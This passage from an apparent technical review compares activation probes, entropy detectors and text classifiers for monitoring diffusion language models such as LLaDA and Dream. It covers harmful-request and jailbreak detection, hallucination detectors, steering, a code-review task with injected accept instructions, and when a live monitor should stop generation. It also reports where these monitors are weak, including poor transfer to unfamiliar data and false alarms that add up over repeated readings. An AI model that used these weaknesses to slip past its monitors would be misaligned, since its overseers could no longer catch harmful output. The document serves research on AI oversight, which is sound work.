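- ToxicChat, with 5,080 training and 5,080 test prompts from real conversations
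- OpenAI-Moderation, with 1,680 prompts, which served only to test monitors trained on WildGuardMix

The models generated 128 positions at four per pass, for 32 steps, but the published operation counts for LLaDA 2.0 mini imply 128 steps. The first table gives F1 on WildGuardMix, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes and over three training runs.

| Monitor | LLaDA base | LLaDA fine-tuned | LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA 2.0 mini |
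|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last step | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 76.1 |
| Linear, majority vote | 84.8 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 79.1 |
| Linear, mean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 79.4 |
| Network, last step | 85.2 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 77.6 |
| Network, mean | 87.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 80.4 |
| Attention | 87.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 80.7 |
| LSTM | 86.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 80.8 |
| D², network | 88.2 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 83.4 |
| D², attention | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 83.5 |

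D²-Monitor outperformed the best alternative on every model, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. On the fine-tuned LLaDA, the network version classified 89.8% of requests correctly and the LSTM 88.2%, a difference of about 28 requests in the test set. The network version caught 84.9% of harmful requests and flagged 6.4% of harmless ones.

Averaging the steps gives mixed results. It improves the linear probe by 3.3 points on LLaDA 2.0 mini, but on LLaDA 1.5 the last step alone is better by 0.5 points. The large gain on LLaDA 2.0 mini, a block model, could be an artifact of caching. If the software stores finished blocks, the final pass computes only the last block, which holds mostly padding when the answer is short.

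On ToxicChat, the choice of probe matters more than the choice of steps:

| Monitor | LLaDA base | LLaDA fine-tuned | LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA 2.0 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last step | 74.7 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| Linear, mean | 78.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| Network, last step | 82.8 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| Network, mean | 84.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Attention | 86.5 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.6 |
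| LSTM | 86.7 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| D², network | 87.9 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| D², attention | 88.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 85.2 |

On the fine-tuned LLaDA, replacing the linear probe at the last denoising step with a small neural network adds 11.8 points. Averaging over all 32 steps adds 2.2 points to the linear probe and nothing to the network. If a linear monitor is weak, a nonlinear probe is therefore a better first thing to try than storing more steps.

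### Where the gain comes from

D²-Monitor changes both the training data of the larger probe and the requests it classifies. Liu and colleagues varied these separately on the fine-tuned LLaDA. The table shows F1 for the network version, averaged over three runs that are separate from those in the ToxicChat table above.

| Larger probe trained on | Larger probe classifies | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
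|---|---|---|---|
| all requests | all requests | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| all requests | routed requests | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| hesitation spans | all requests | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| hesitation spans | routed requests | 89.5 | 90.3 |

On WildGuardMix, most of the gain comes from training on hard requests. On ToxicChat, neither change helps much alone, but together they add 3.2 points. A probe trained only on hard requests may handle easy ones poorly there, so leaving those to the linear probe would help.

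To compare routing signals, Liu and colleagues retrained the larger probe on the ToxicChat requests that each signal selected. Routing by margin selected more of the requests where a larger probe helps. When half of the requests were counted as hesitant, the larger probe was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests routed by margin, and about 7 points more accurate on those routed by entropy or confidence.

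A simpler rule would route every request whose mean margin is close to zero. It would make the same choice in the worked example, where the two means are 1.65 and 0.1. Liu and colleagues do not appear to have tested this rule. They found that margins near the threshold tend to stay there for several steps, so the two rules would probably agree on most requests. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear whether counting individual steps works any better than averaging their margins.

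The choice of steps for the larger probe matters little. The next table compares several choices on ToxicChat, with the same requests routed each time.

| Steps the larger probe reads | Average number | F1, network | F1, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first hesitation step to the last | 16.9 | 90.51 | 90.35 |
| Hesitation steps only | 12.9 | 90.00 | 90.22 |
| The 4 smallest margins | 4 | 89.76 | 89.14 |
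| The 16 smallest margins | 16 | 90.16 | 89.68 |
| All steps | 32 | 90.13 | 89.66 |

The span scores highest in both columns, but the results come from a single run and no difference exceeds 1.2 points. When Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each option, reading all steps came within 0.2 points of reading the span. With the network version, reading only four well-chosen steps lowers the score by less than a point. The monitor still has to score every step to find those four, so this saves computation only for the larger probe.

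The layer made little difference either. On WildGuardMix, F1 stayed between 89.1 and 89.7 for layers 20, 24, 28 and 32.

### Other step counts and reveal rules

D²-Monitor also kept its lead on the fine-tuned LLaDA when Liu and colleagues changed the generation settings without retraining the monitors. They had trained the monitors on responses of 128 positions, revealed four at a time, and tested them with one, two, four and eight positions per pass (128, 64, 32 and 16 steps). They also shortened the response to as few as 16 positions, and replaced the low-confidence reveal rule with a random rule and one based on entropy.

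The threshold $\lambda$ counts steps, so it should change with the number of denoising steps. For the network version on ToxicChat, the best value was 24 out of 32. With 16 steps, the count could never exceed 24, so the larger probe would never run. With 128 steps, 25 hesitation steps would be enough to run it, even though they make up only a fifth of the run. Setting $\lambda$ as a share of the steps avoids both problems. On ToxicChat with 32 steps, F1 varied by less than 0.8 points for any $\lambda$ between 4 and 27, so the exact share is not critical.

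### Prompt labels and the missing first step

The robustness to settings may arise because all three datasets label the prompt, which stays the same however the model writes its answer. The steps also differ less for such a label than they would for a property of the answer. The state at every step contains the complete prompt, and once the prompt is known, the response adds no information about whether the prompt is harmful, so $I(S_t; Y)$ is the same at every step. Later steps can only make the label easier to read or let the monitor average out noise.

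The linear probe has learned to recognise harmful requests, so the small margin at a hesitation step means only that the averaged activation resembles both classes. It isn't evidence that the model is wavering between compliance and refusal.

For a prompt label, the most useful comparison would be with a monitor that reads step 0, because it could block the request before the model writes anything. But the single-step monitors in the main tables all read the last step, when the average over positions includes the finished answer and its padding. The tables show that combining several steps often beats reading only the last one, but not whether reading only step 0 would do just as well. The results of Hazimeh and colleagues suggest that it might come close, since their classifiers detected most jailbreaks from the prompt and the masked response at step 0.

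Monitors trained on WildGuardMix did noticeably worse on the other two datasets. The table gives F1.

| Monitor | Base, ToxicChat | Base, OpenAI-Moderation | Fine-tuned, ToxicChat | Fine-tuned, OpenAI-Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last step | 64.8 | 62.4 | 69.0 | 67.4 |
| Linear, mean | 68.1 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 64.5 |
| Attention | 70.8 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 65.4 |
| LSTM | 66.1 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 67.7 |
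| D², network | 70.7 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 68.2 |
| D², attention | 71.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 69.1 |

With the fine-tuned LLaDA on OpenAI-Moderation, averaging over the denoising steps made the linear probe 2.9 points worse than using only the last step. The last-step probe also beat the attention rule there and came within 0.8 points of the network version of D²-Monitor.

D²-Monitor had an advantage in this test because Liu and colleagues tuned $\tau$ and $\lambda$ on labelled data from each new dataset, using a fifth of ToxicChat's training set and a tenth of OpenAI-Moderation. The other monitors have no such settings. On ToxicChat with the fine-tuned LLaDA, F1 varied by about 3.5 points over the values tested, more than D²-Monitor's 1.9-point lead over attention. An engineer without labels for the new kind of request might choose values that lose that lead.

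Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies text for safety, on the same WildGuardMix data. It matched D²-Monitor on WildGuardMix, with an F1 of 89.9, and did better than every activation monitor on the unfamiliar data, with 80.4 on ToxicChat and 74.5 on OpenAI-Moderation. But it has over 2,000 times as many parameters as D²-Monitor uses per request, and needs a separate model call each time. The extra computation may be worthwhile for requests unlike the training data.

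### HIVE and the last eight passes

There is more reason to read late steps when a monitor predicts a property of the answer. *HIVE* (Zhao, Zhao and Yu, 2026) describes a detector for hallucinations in the finished answers of Dream and LLaDA. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and NQOpenLike, the paper's name for a set derived from Google's Natural Questions. Dream generated each answer in 64 passes and LLaDA in 32, with at most 32 tokens per answer and no random sampling.

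HIVE keeps only the last eight passes. In each pass, it records the activations at the last position and at up to 16 positions whose word has changed since the previous pass. In a masked model, these are the positions that have just received a word. A fixed random projection compresses each activation to 64 numbers. For every layer, HIVE averages the compressed vectors from the changed positions and joins this average to the vector from the last position, which gives 128 numbers per pass and layer.

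That leaves $8 \times 28 = 224$ step-layer pairs for Dream and $8 \times 32 = 256$ for LLaDA. A small selector network scores each pair's relevance based on its activations, step and layer. It learns these scores by predicting whether answers are wrong, and HIVE keeps the 16 highest-scoring pairs for each answer. A fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B then takes 16 vectors made from the selected activations, followed by the text of the question and answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

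A 7-billion-parameter model can often recognise a wrong answer from the text alone, so Zhao and colleagues trained a control with the same Qwen model, labels and training settings, but without the activations.

| Model | Questions | AUC, text only | AUC, HIVE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | HotpotQA | 0.894 | 0.918 | 0.023 |
| Dream | NQOpenLike | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.021 |
| Dream | TriviaQA | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.038 |
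| LLaDA | HotpotQA | 0.892 | 0.909 | 0.017 |
| LLaDA | NQOpenLike | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.046 |
| LLaDA | TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.043 |

The activations helped in all six cases, by 0.032 on average. TriviaQA and HotpotQA have about 14,000 and 18,000 test questions, so their sampling error is small. NQOpenLike has only 1,752, of which about 300 had correct answers, so an AUC on that dataset has a standard error of about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues trained each system only once, so some of the differences could also be due to chance variation in training.

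The text-only control also beat TraceDet in all six cases, although it uses only the question and answer, while TraceDet uses the decoding process. More than half of HIVE's lead over TraceDet on TriviaQA with Dream (0.924 against 0.834) comes from having a trained language model check the text, so comparing the two methods without the control would overstate the benefit of reading activations.

Qwen-2.5-7B also labelled the answers. A detector built on the same model may partly learn to reproduce the labelling errors, which would inflate the AUCs. The text-only control has the same advantage, so the gain over it is more reliable than the absolute scores.

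### What HIVE's selection contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested HIVE's components with Dream on TriviaQA.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete HIVE | 0.924 |
| No information about the layer | 0.914 |
| No information about the step | 0.909 |
| Last position only | 0.905 |
| Changed positions only | 0.899 |
| 16 layers from the final pass | 0.892 |
| Mismatched activations | 0.886 |
| Text only | 0.885 |
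| Pairs spread evenly over the eight passes | 0.883 |
| 16 random pairs | 0.859 |
| Activations only, without text | 0.848 |

Mismatched activations did no better than text alone, so the gain does not come merely from the 16 extra inputs. The last position and the changed positions both helped. When the answer is short, the last position probably holds padding and could then act as a fixed summary position. The changed positions follow the words as they appear.

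Restricting HIVE to the final pass lowered its score by 0.032, which seems to favour reading several steps, but the restriction also changed which layers and words it read. Dream has only 28 layers, so the restricted version had to use more than half of them, including some that the full selector might never choose. Dream also revealed about one word every two passes, so the final pass contained at most about one newly revealed word, compared with about four across all eight passes. A fairer test would keep the best few layers and the same positions, and change only the number of passes.

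Activations from random pairs led to worse results than no activations. This is strange because the language model could in principle learn to ignore them. Perhaps it was trained on well-chosen pairs and then given unfamiliar ones. If so, the low scores for random and evenly spread pairs make the selector look more valuable than it is.

Zhao and colleagues report that the selector concentrated on a small subset of steps and layers. In their example for Dream, the pairs include layer 27, the last layer, at retained steps 2 and 3, and layer 24 at retained step 0. If the eight retained passes are numbered forwards from 0, these are steps 58, 59 and 56 of the original run. One example is little evidence of which pairs are best in general, but it shows that the selector could prefer earlier passes to the final one.

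HIVE is also too slow to be a lightweight monitor. Dream took 1.28 seconds on average to generate an answer, and the complete pipeline took 3.24 seconds. Most of the extra time goes to the second language model. Recording the activations added about 10% to generation time, much more than one would expect from the arithmetic of a linear probe, so engineers should measure the time taken to copy activations as well as to score them.

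HIVE cannot show when hallucinations first become detectable, because it discards everything before step 24 in LLaDA and step 56 in Dream. A signal that the selector finds at the first retained pass may have been present since step 0. Keeping eight passes spread evenly over the run would take the same storage. Comparing a probe on each of those passes with one that reads only the question could then locate the onset to within four steps in LLaDA and eight in Dream.

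## Whether activations add to the text and the token probabilities

Activations are worth reading only if they improve on two signals that take less compute to use and are available at every denoising step. These are the partly written text, which a separate classifier can read, and the model's token probabilities at each position, which the sampler already needs. HIVE's text-only control had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.89, and activations added only about 0.03, which suggests that the improvement can be small.

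In standard sampling, the prompt and the partial text determine the activations, and the last layer's activations determine the token probabilities. Activations can therefore make information easier for a small classifier to extract, but they cannot contain information that is missing from the prompt and partial text.

Researchers usually summarise the probabilities at a position by their entropy,

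$$H_t(i) = -\sum_v p_{t,i}(v)\,\log p_{t,i}(v),$$

where $p_{t,i}(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ at position $i$ and step $t$. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if two words are equally likely.

A linear probe can miss the entropy of the token probabilities even though the activations determine it. Suppose only two words are possible, and one component of the activation is the difference between their scores. At a difference of 3 or −3, the model gives one word a probability of 95%, and the entropy is 0.19 nats. At a difference of 0, the words are equally likely, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. No linear function of the difference can rank the uncertain case above both confident ones, so a linear probe can do worse than a simple entropy score.

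Entropy cannot distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a diffusion model was asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790. The model answered "Philadelphia" in its drafts from early in the run to the end, but the reference answer was New York. If the model was sure of "Philadelphia" throughout, only its activations or outside knowledge could expose the error.

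### Passing and failing attempts at the same problem

The most direct comparison of activations with probabilities in diffusion models is *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, by Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026). They probed six diffusion models that write code, including the 7-billion-parameter DiffuCoder and both sizes of LLaDA 2.0. Each model attempted short programming problems several times, and an attempt counted as correct if it passed the available tests.

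They kept only problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt. For each problem, they calculated how often a passing attempt scored above a failing one, then averaged over problems. Recognising hard problems does not improve a probe's result on this measure. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. It reports that activations added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but still distinguished between two answers to the same question.

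The probe was a difference of means, applied to the average activation over the response. Its AUC at the best layer ranged from about 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for the larger LLaDA 2.0, so the activations of all six models carried some information about correctness.

Failing programs might also look different from working ones, for example by being longer or less tidy. To test whether the probe detects only such differences in style, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to working code, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared altered programs that still passed the tests with altered programs that failed. The AUC for DiffuCoder was 0.670 on 392 altered programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another, so the probe detects more than style. These AUCs are lower than those for complete attempts. Style could be helping the probe on complete attempts, but the programs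 also came from different sets of problems, which could explain the gap.

They then compared the probe with the model's confidence, using separate sets of attempts for DiffuCoder and for Qwen2.5-Coder, a left-to-right model.

| Model | Signal | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | probe | 0.842 |
| DiffuCoder | entropy at visible words | 0.838 |
| DiffuCoder | probability of the finished program with the response masked again | 0.798 |
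| Qwen2.5-Coder | probe | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | probability of the finished program | 0.703 |

The paper's summary table appears to list entropy's score as 0.798, but the text explicitly gives it as 0.838. Either way, the probe scores 0.004 higher than the stronger of the two measures.

That lead is too small to mean anything. The DiffuCoder comparison covers 95 attempts at 19 problems, with five attempts each. Five attempts form at most six pairs of one passing and one failing program, so reversing the order of a single pair changes the average by at least

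$$\frac{1}{6 \times 19} \approx 0.009,$$

more than twice the lead. The probe also had an advantage, because Miglani and colleagues reported its best layer without choosing that layer on separate problems. Guessing would give an average of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08, so both signals clearly work, but the data cannot rank them.

All the DiffuCoder activations in this comparison come from the last of 32 steps, when the program is almost complete. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether activations predict failure earlier than entropy does, which would be the greatest benefit of a monitor. By the last step, an engineer could also run the program or have another model check it. Text classifiers are strong alternatives in other settings too. For example, Llama Guard matched D²-Monitor on familiar requests and beat it on unfamiliar ones.

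Probes have also done worse than token probabilities in left-to-right models. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compared the two on an AI agent's calls to software tools. With Qwen2.5-7B, entropy and two other uncertainty measures beat the probe in all four conditions. In one of them, entropy had an AUC of 0.782 and the probe had 0.575. In one condition with the 14B version, the probe's AUC was 0.431, which is worse than guessing.

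### Why a readable signal may not help repair code

Even if activations add little to detection, they might still help correct the model. Miglani and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations during generation. In their first experiment, DiffuCoder passed 43.3% of problems without steering and 42.9% on average with random directions. Steering towards "passing" lowered the rate to 38.8%, and steering towards "failing" lowered it to 29.8%.

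In a second experiment, on 30 problems, Miglani and colleagues steered at every denoising step, with a shift 0.4 times as long as the average activation in the response. In some versions, they shifted only positions that still held a mask. They also tested a learned direction, fitted to make the words of eight reference solutions more probable.

| Direction added | Positions | Passed, of 30 | Compiled, of 30 |
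|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing | all | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing | all | 5 | 16 |
| Towards passing | masked | 15 | 25 |
| Towards failing | masked | 10 | 21 |
| Random | masked | 16 | 25 |
| Learned | all | 5 | 9 |
| Learned | masked | 7 | 12 |

Shifting activations against the probe direction damages the code far more than a random shift of the same size, so the direction clearly affects the code. But shifting along it does not repair anything. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal for "wrong" is too coarse to repair code, because one program needs a different loop condition and another needs a missing line.

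A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose three components of an activation each track one kind of bug. A correct program has 0 in all three, and a failing program has −1 in one and 0 in the other two. If the bugs are equally common, the difference between the correct and failing means is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Projecting onto this direction gives every correct program a score of 0 and every failing one −1/3, so the probe separates them perfectly. But steering along this direction until the faulty component reaches 0 also raises the other two from 0 to 1, so it fixes one part of the program and disturbs two that were fine.

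Later layers may also undo the shift, as they did when Rulli and colleagues altered the progress signal in LLaDA's early layers. If the steering direction came from last-step activations, as in the comparison with entropy, it describes nearly finished code and may also be a poor fit for a response that is mostly masks.

Steering that adapts to the current draft has worked better than a fixed direction on factual questions. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network that compares the current activations with the previous complete draft and computes a separate shift for each position and step. A second network sets the shift's strength based on the step and the entropy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers from LLaDA from 49.2% to 57.4%, compared with 50.0% for a fixed direction. *OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty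 and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model's uncertainty instead of a trained classifier, reached 51.2% in the same comparison.

The percentages for the unsteered model and the adaptive method are consistent with a test set of 122 questions, so the improvement would be about ten answers. The networks were also trained on correct answers, so they could learn what to write as well as when the draft was wrong, whereas a probe trained on pass and fail labels learns only when the draft is wrong.

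### Detectors that use entropy over the whole run

Four detectors use the model's uncertainty throughout denoising to decide whether an answer is false or unsupported. Their papers all test LLaDA and Dream on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge), with settings of 64 and 128. The table gives the average AUC over the six combinations of dataset and setting.

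| Detector | Input | Steps given most weight | Needs labels | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | entropy at every position | a learned selection | yes | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD | three entropy summaries per step | the final steps, learned | yes | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| TRE | entropy of words as they appear | late steps, by design | no | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DeMTS | entropy and contextual embeddings | late steps, partly by design | yes | 0.873 | 0.874 |

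**TraceDet** records the entropy at every position and step. A network gives each step a probability $p$ of being kept, and a classifier sees only the kept steps. Training rewards correct classifications and charges each step a penalty of

$$p\log\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the intended share of steps. With $\tau = 0.25$, a step with $p = 0.25$ costs nothing, while keeping a step for certain costs 1.39. The classifier therefore keeps a step reliably only if it helps enough with the prediction.

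Chang and colleagues got the best results with $\tau$ between 0.2 and 0.3, or about 13 to 19 steps of a 64-step run. On LLaDA, averaging the entropy over all steps gave an AUC of 0.628. A trained classifier reached 0.691 without step selection and 0.720 with it, so most of the improvement over averaging came from training a classifier on the whole entropy pattern. With only 200 questions in each test set, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.035, so the benefit of selecting steps is uncertain.

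TraceDet also beat three methods that use activations, whose averages on LLaDA were between 0.556 and 0.632. This is weak evidence against activations, because the three methods were designed for left-to-right models and none was a supervised probe fitted to the denoising steps. The timings are more informative, and show that using activations need not be much slower than using entropy. For 100 answers, TraceDet took 148 seconds, and two of the activation methods took 141 and 160 seconds.

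**DynHD** first removes padding, which dilutes an average of entropies just as it dilutes an average of probe scores. At each step, it records three numbers for the remaining positions: the mean entropy, the maximum entropy, and the mean of the few highest entropies. A network trained only on correct answers predicts how these numbers should change over the steps for a given question, and a classifier uses the difference between the predicted and actual values.

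In a plot for LLaDA on TriviaQA, the learned weights were concentrated in the final steps, where false answers often stay uncertain or become uncertain again. But choosing which positions to include mattered more than weighting the steps. *DynHD* reports that leaving the padding in lowered the average AUC by about 0.09 on LLaDA and 0.11 on Dream, while weighting all steps equally lowered it by about 0.02.

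**TRE** needs no training. Its weighted sum of the entropies of newly revealed words is

$$\text{TRE} = \sum_t \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i\ \text{revealed at step}\ t} H_t(i).$$

A word with an entropy of 2 adds 0.5 to the score a quarter of the way through and almost 2 at the end. *TRE* compares this formula with simpler ones on LLaDA.

| Entropy used | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
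| All positions | 0.640 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Positions still masked | 0.639 | 0.708 | 0.759 |
| Words revealed earlier | 0.539 | 0.840 | 0.602 |
| Words being revealed, equal weights | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| Words being revealed, rising weights | 0.822 | 0.856 | 0.790 |

Once the score uses the right positions, giving late steps more weight adds at most 0.011. Words revealed early have almost no entropy, so even an unweighted sum comes mainly from words revealed late. Because TRE is a sum and not an average, it tends to rise with the number of uncertain words. If false answers are longer, length could account for part of the result. Testing answers of equal length would measure this effect.

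**DeMTS** standardises entropy across positions within each step, which removes the general decline over the run. It then groups positions that behave similarly, so it can follow a group even when words appear in different places in different answers. Attention between groups starts at zero and grows steadily towards the last step, because DeMTS treats early relationships as unreliable. Without the standardisation, the average AUC on LLaDA fell from 0.873 to 0.835. With fixed positions instead of groups, it fell from 0.873 to 0.798.

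DeMTS forms its groups partly from the diffusion model's contextual embeddings, which are a kind of activation. It has the highest scores in the table, but the main experiments include no version without the embeddings, so they do not show whether activations contributed to its lead.

The differences between the four detectors are less certain than the table suggests. The three later papers repeat TraceDet's published scores exactly, although Chang and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-8B to judge open-ended answers and DynHD's labels came from GPT-4o-mini. Some of the lead over TraceDet could therefore come from easier labels or different test questions.

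The trained detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, DynHD averaged 0.729 and DeMTS 0.735. TRE, which sums the entropy of newly revealed words, avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to data, though its threshold may still need adjusting. It is a sensible baseline for a new monitor on LLaDA or Dream. If a probe cannot beat TRE on the same answers, there is not yet a reason to use activations.

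### Late separation and early readability

In the runs plotted in *TRE*, the total entropy of newly revealed words stays near zero for most of the process, then rises to about 2 or 3 for false answers and much less for true ones. Other results suggest that earlier steps are also informative. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Li and colleagues found the correct answer in the model's draft by the halfway point of denoising for up to 99% of questions. Hazimeh and colleagues detected most jailbreaks at step 0.

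These findings are compatible because they concern different labels. A request is harmful or harmless before the first pass, so a classifier can detect this immediately. Whether an answer is false may depend on a single name that the sampler chooses near the end. The percentages from Li and colleagues cover only correct answers, so they are not evidence of how early one could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

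The signals also differ, because TRE counts a word's entropy only when the sampler reveals the word. If a name has an entropy of 2 at step 0 and the same entropy when it is revealed at step 60, TRE registers the uncertainty at step 60. A probe on the masked position might have detected it up to 60 steps earlier, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

Ranking the signals by timing would require scoring the same runs with the same labels at every step. The comparison should include the entropy at masked positions, a probe on those positions, and a classifier that reads only the question. Chiu and Liu came closest to this comparison for correctness, but at step 0 their probes seem to have detected mainly question difficulty. A later rise in entropy's AUC could be more useful than an early probe that detects only difficulty.

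The comparison also has to stay within one kind of task. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), which tests whether entropy predicts correctness in DiffusionGemma, analyses each kind of task separately and treats pooled results as invalid. For example, if code has lower entropy and fewer errors than trivia, a pooled AUC would be high even if entropy didn't predict correctness within either task.

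### Original computations and replays

An activation monitor that works well may not need the activations from the original run, because a model that rereads the finished conversation might produce equally useful ones. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four left-to-right models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families.

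In the main task, a model judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, once without a hint and once with a hint favouring one answer. The monitor was given the run with the hint and had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. The monitor was a small set of extra weights inside the model, active only after the conversation ended, so it could use information from every layer and position.

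Oldfield and colleagues trained separate monitors on the original run and on three kinds of replay, using the original run's labels for all of them. One replay paraphrased the post. Another kept the exact words but put the whole conversation into a single user message. The third kept the words and format but added a system prompt. They also tested the answer margin, the difference in log-probability between the model's two possible answers.

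| Signal | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Replay, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Replay, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run performed best on all four models, but it beat the strongest replay by at most 0.014. On Gemma-4-12B, the 95% confidence intervals for its gains over the two word-for-word replays included zero.

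The answer margin did almost as well here, but it was unreliable in a second task, where the models reviewed proposed code changes that sometimes contained an injected instruction to accept them. On Qwen3-14B, the margin's AUC was 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the original run and 0.93 for the best replay. On Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the original run 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

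The original activations helped most when paraphrasing the post changed the label. In these cases, the margin's AUC was up to 0.275 lower than in the others, and the monitor trained on the original run scored highest on every model. Averaging over all cases can therefore hide a benefit in those where the model's behaviour depends on exact wording.

None of this has been shown for diffusion models, and the comparison would not apply directly to them. In a left-to-right model, replaying the exact conversation reproduces essentially the same activations, and Oldfield and colleagues used this to rebuild the original run for training. In LLaDA, one pass over the finished answer produces activations that never occurred while the answer was being generated, when the model's inputs still contained masks. Reproducing the original activations would require the partial text from every step and, with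 caching, the stored keys and values.

An engineer can make the easier comparison first, by training one monitor on the activations from all 32 steps and another on the activations from a single extra pass over the finished answer, using the same labels for both. If the first monitor does better, the activations from the run contain useful information that is hard to recover from the finished answer alone. If the two do equally well, the stored activations are unnecessary for checking finished answers, and their remaining advantage is that a monitor can use them before the answer is complete.

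## Running a monitor while the text is being generated

A monitor that runs during generation can stop a response before the model finishes it, which avoids the remaining passes, but waiting gives the monitor more evidence. The best time to act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### The cost of acting at a given step

Suppose the monitor takes one reading, at step $t$ of a $T$-step run, and either stops the run or lets it finish. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $m_t$ the share of harmful requests the monitor misses at that step, and $f_t$ the share of harmless requests it stops. A miss costs $C_M$, a false alarm costs $C_F$ and each pass costs $c$. The monitor stops a share $s_t = \pi(1-m_t) + (1-\pi)f_t$ of all runs and saves $T-1-t$ passes on each, so the expected cost per request is

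$$J(t) = \pi\, m_t\, C_M + (1-\pi)\, f_t\, C_F + c\,\bigl[\,T - s_t\,(T-1-t)\,\bigr].$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, with 32 steps per run. All the numbers are invented. The unit is one pass, so $c = 1$, and a false alarm counts as 50 passes. The last three columns give the total in passes for three different penalties for a miss.

| Step read | Harmful missed | Harmless stopped | Passes saved | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
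|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 2,976 | 31,624 | 34,824 | 70,824 |
| 7 | 25 | 27 | 2,448 | 31,402 | 33,402 | 55,902 |
| 15 | 15 | 18 | 1,648 | 31,552 | 32,752 | 46,252 |
| 31 | 12 | 18 | 0 | 33,140 | 34,100 | 44,900 |

The best step is 7 if a miss counts as much as 20 passes, 15 if it counts as much as 100, and 31 if it counts as much as 1,000. Waiting until step 31 instead of step 15 catches three more harmful requests but saves 1,648 fewer passes, so it is worthwhile only if a miss counts as much as more than about 549 passes. For a safety monitor, a miss will often count for much more than that, and then saving computation is a poor reason to act early. Saving computation matters more for a monitor that predicts ordinary failures, as in Chiu and Liu's early-stopping simulation. They ran it offline and note that a live version would need a threshold calibrated on separate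 data.

Delay also matters if users see the text before the run ends. Suppose the 32 steps fill four blocks of 32 words, with eight steps per block, and the software shows each block as soon as it is finished. A monitor that acts at step 15 can still hold back the second block, but the user has already seen the first. If the software shows nothing until the end, a late reading doesn't expose the user to any more text.

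A monitor that reads every step can decide each time whether to stop or wait. Let $p$ be the current probability that the request is harmful, and $V_t(p)$ the lowest expected cost from step $t$ on. Then

$$V_t(p) = \min\bigl\{(1-p)\,C_F,\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(p')]\bigr\},$$

where $p'$ is the probability after the next reading. After the last pass, the choice is between blocking the answer, at a cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and releasing it, at a cost of $p\,C_M$.

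Another reading is worth having only if it could change the monitor's decision. If $p = 0.6$ with one pass left, and the losses are 50 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 1 for a pass, the monitor would block if it stopped now, with an expected loss of 20. If the last reading will move $p$ to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, the monitor would block in the first case (expected loss 5) and release in the second (expected loss 30). Waiting then has an expected loss of 17.5 plus 1 for the pass, or 18.5. If the reading can only move $p$ to 0.65 or 0.55, the monitor would block either way, and waiting raises the expected loss to 21.

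### False alarms over repeated readings

Every reading is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 32 independent readings has a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses flagged at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} = 27.5\%.$$

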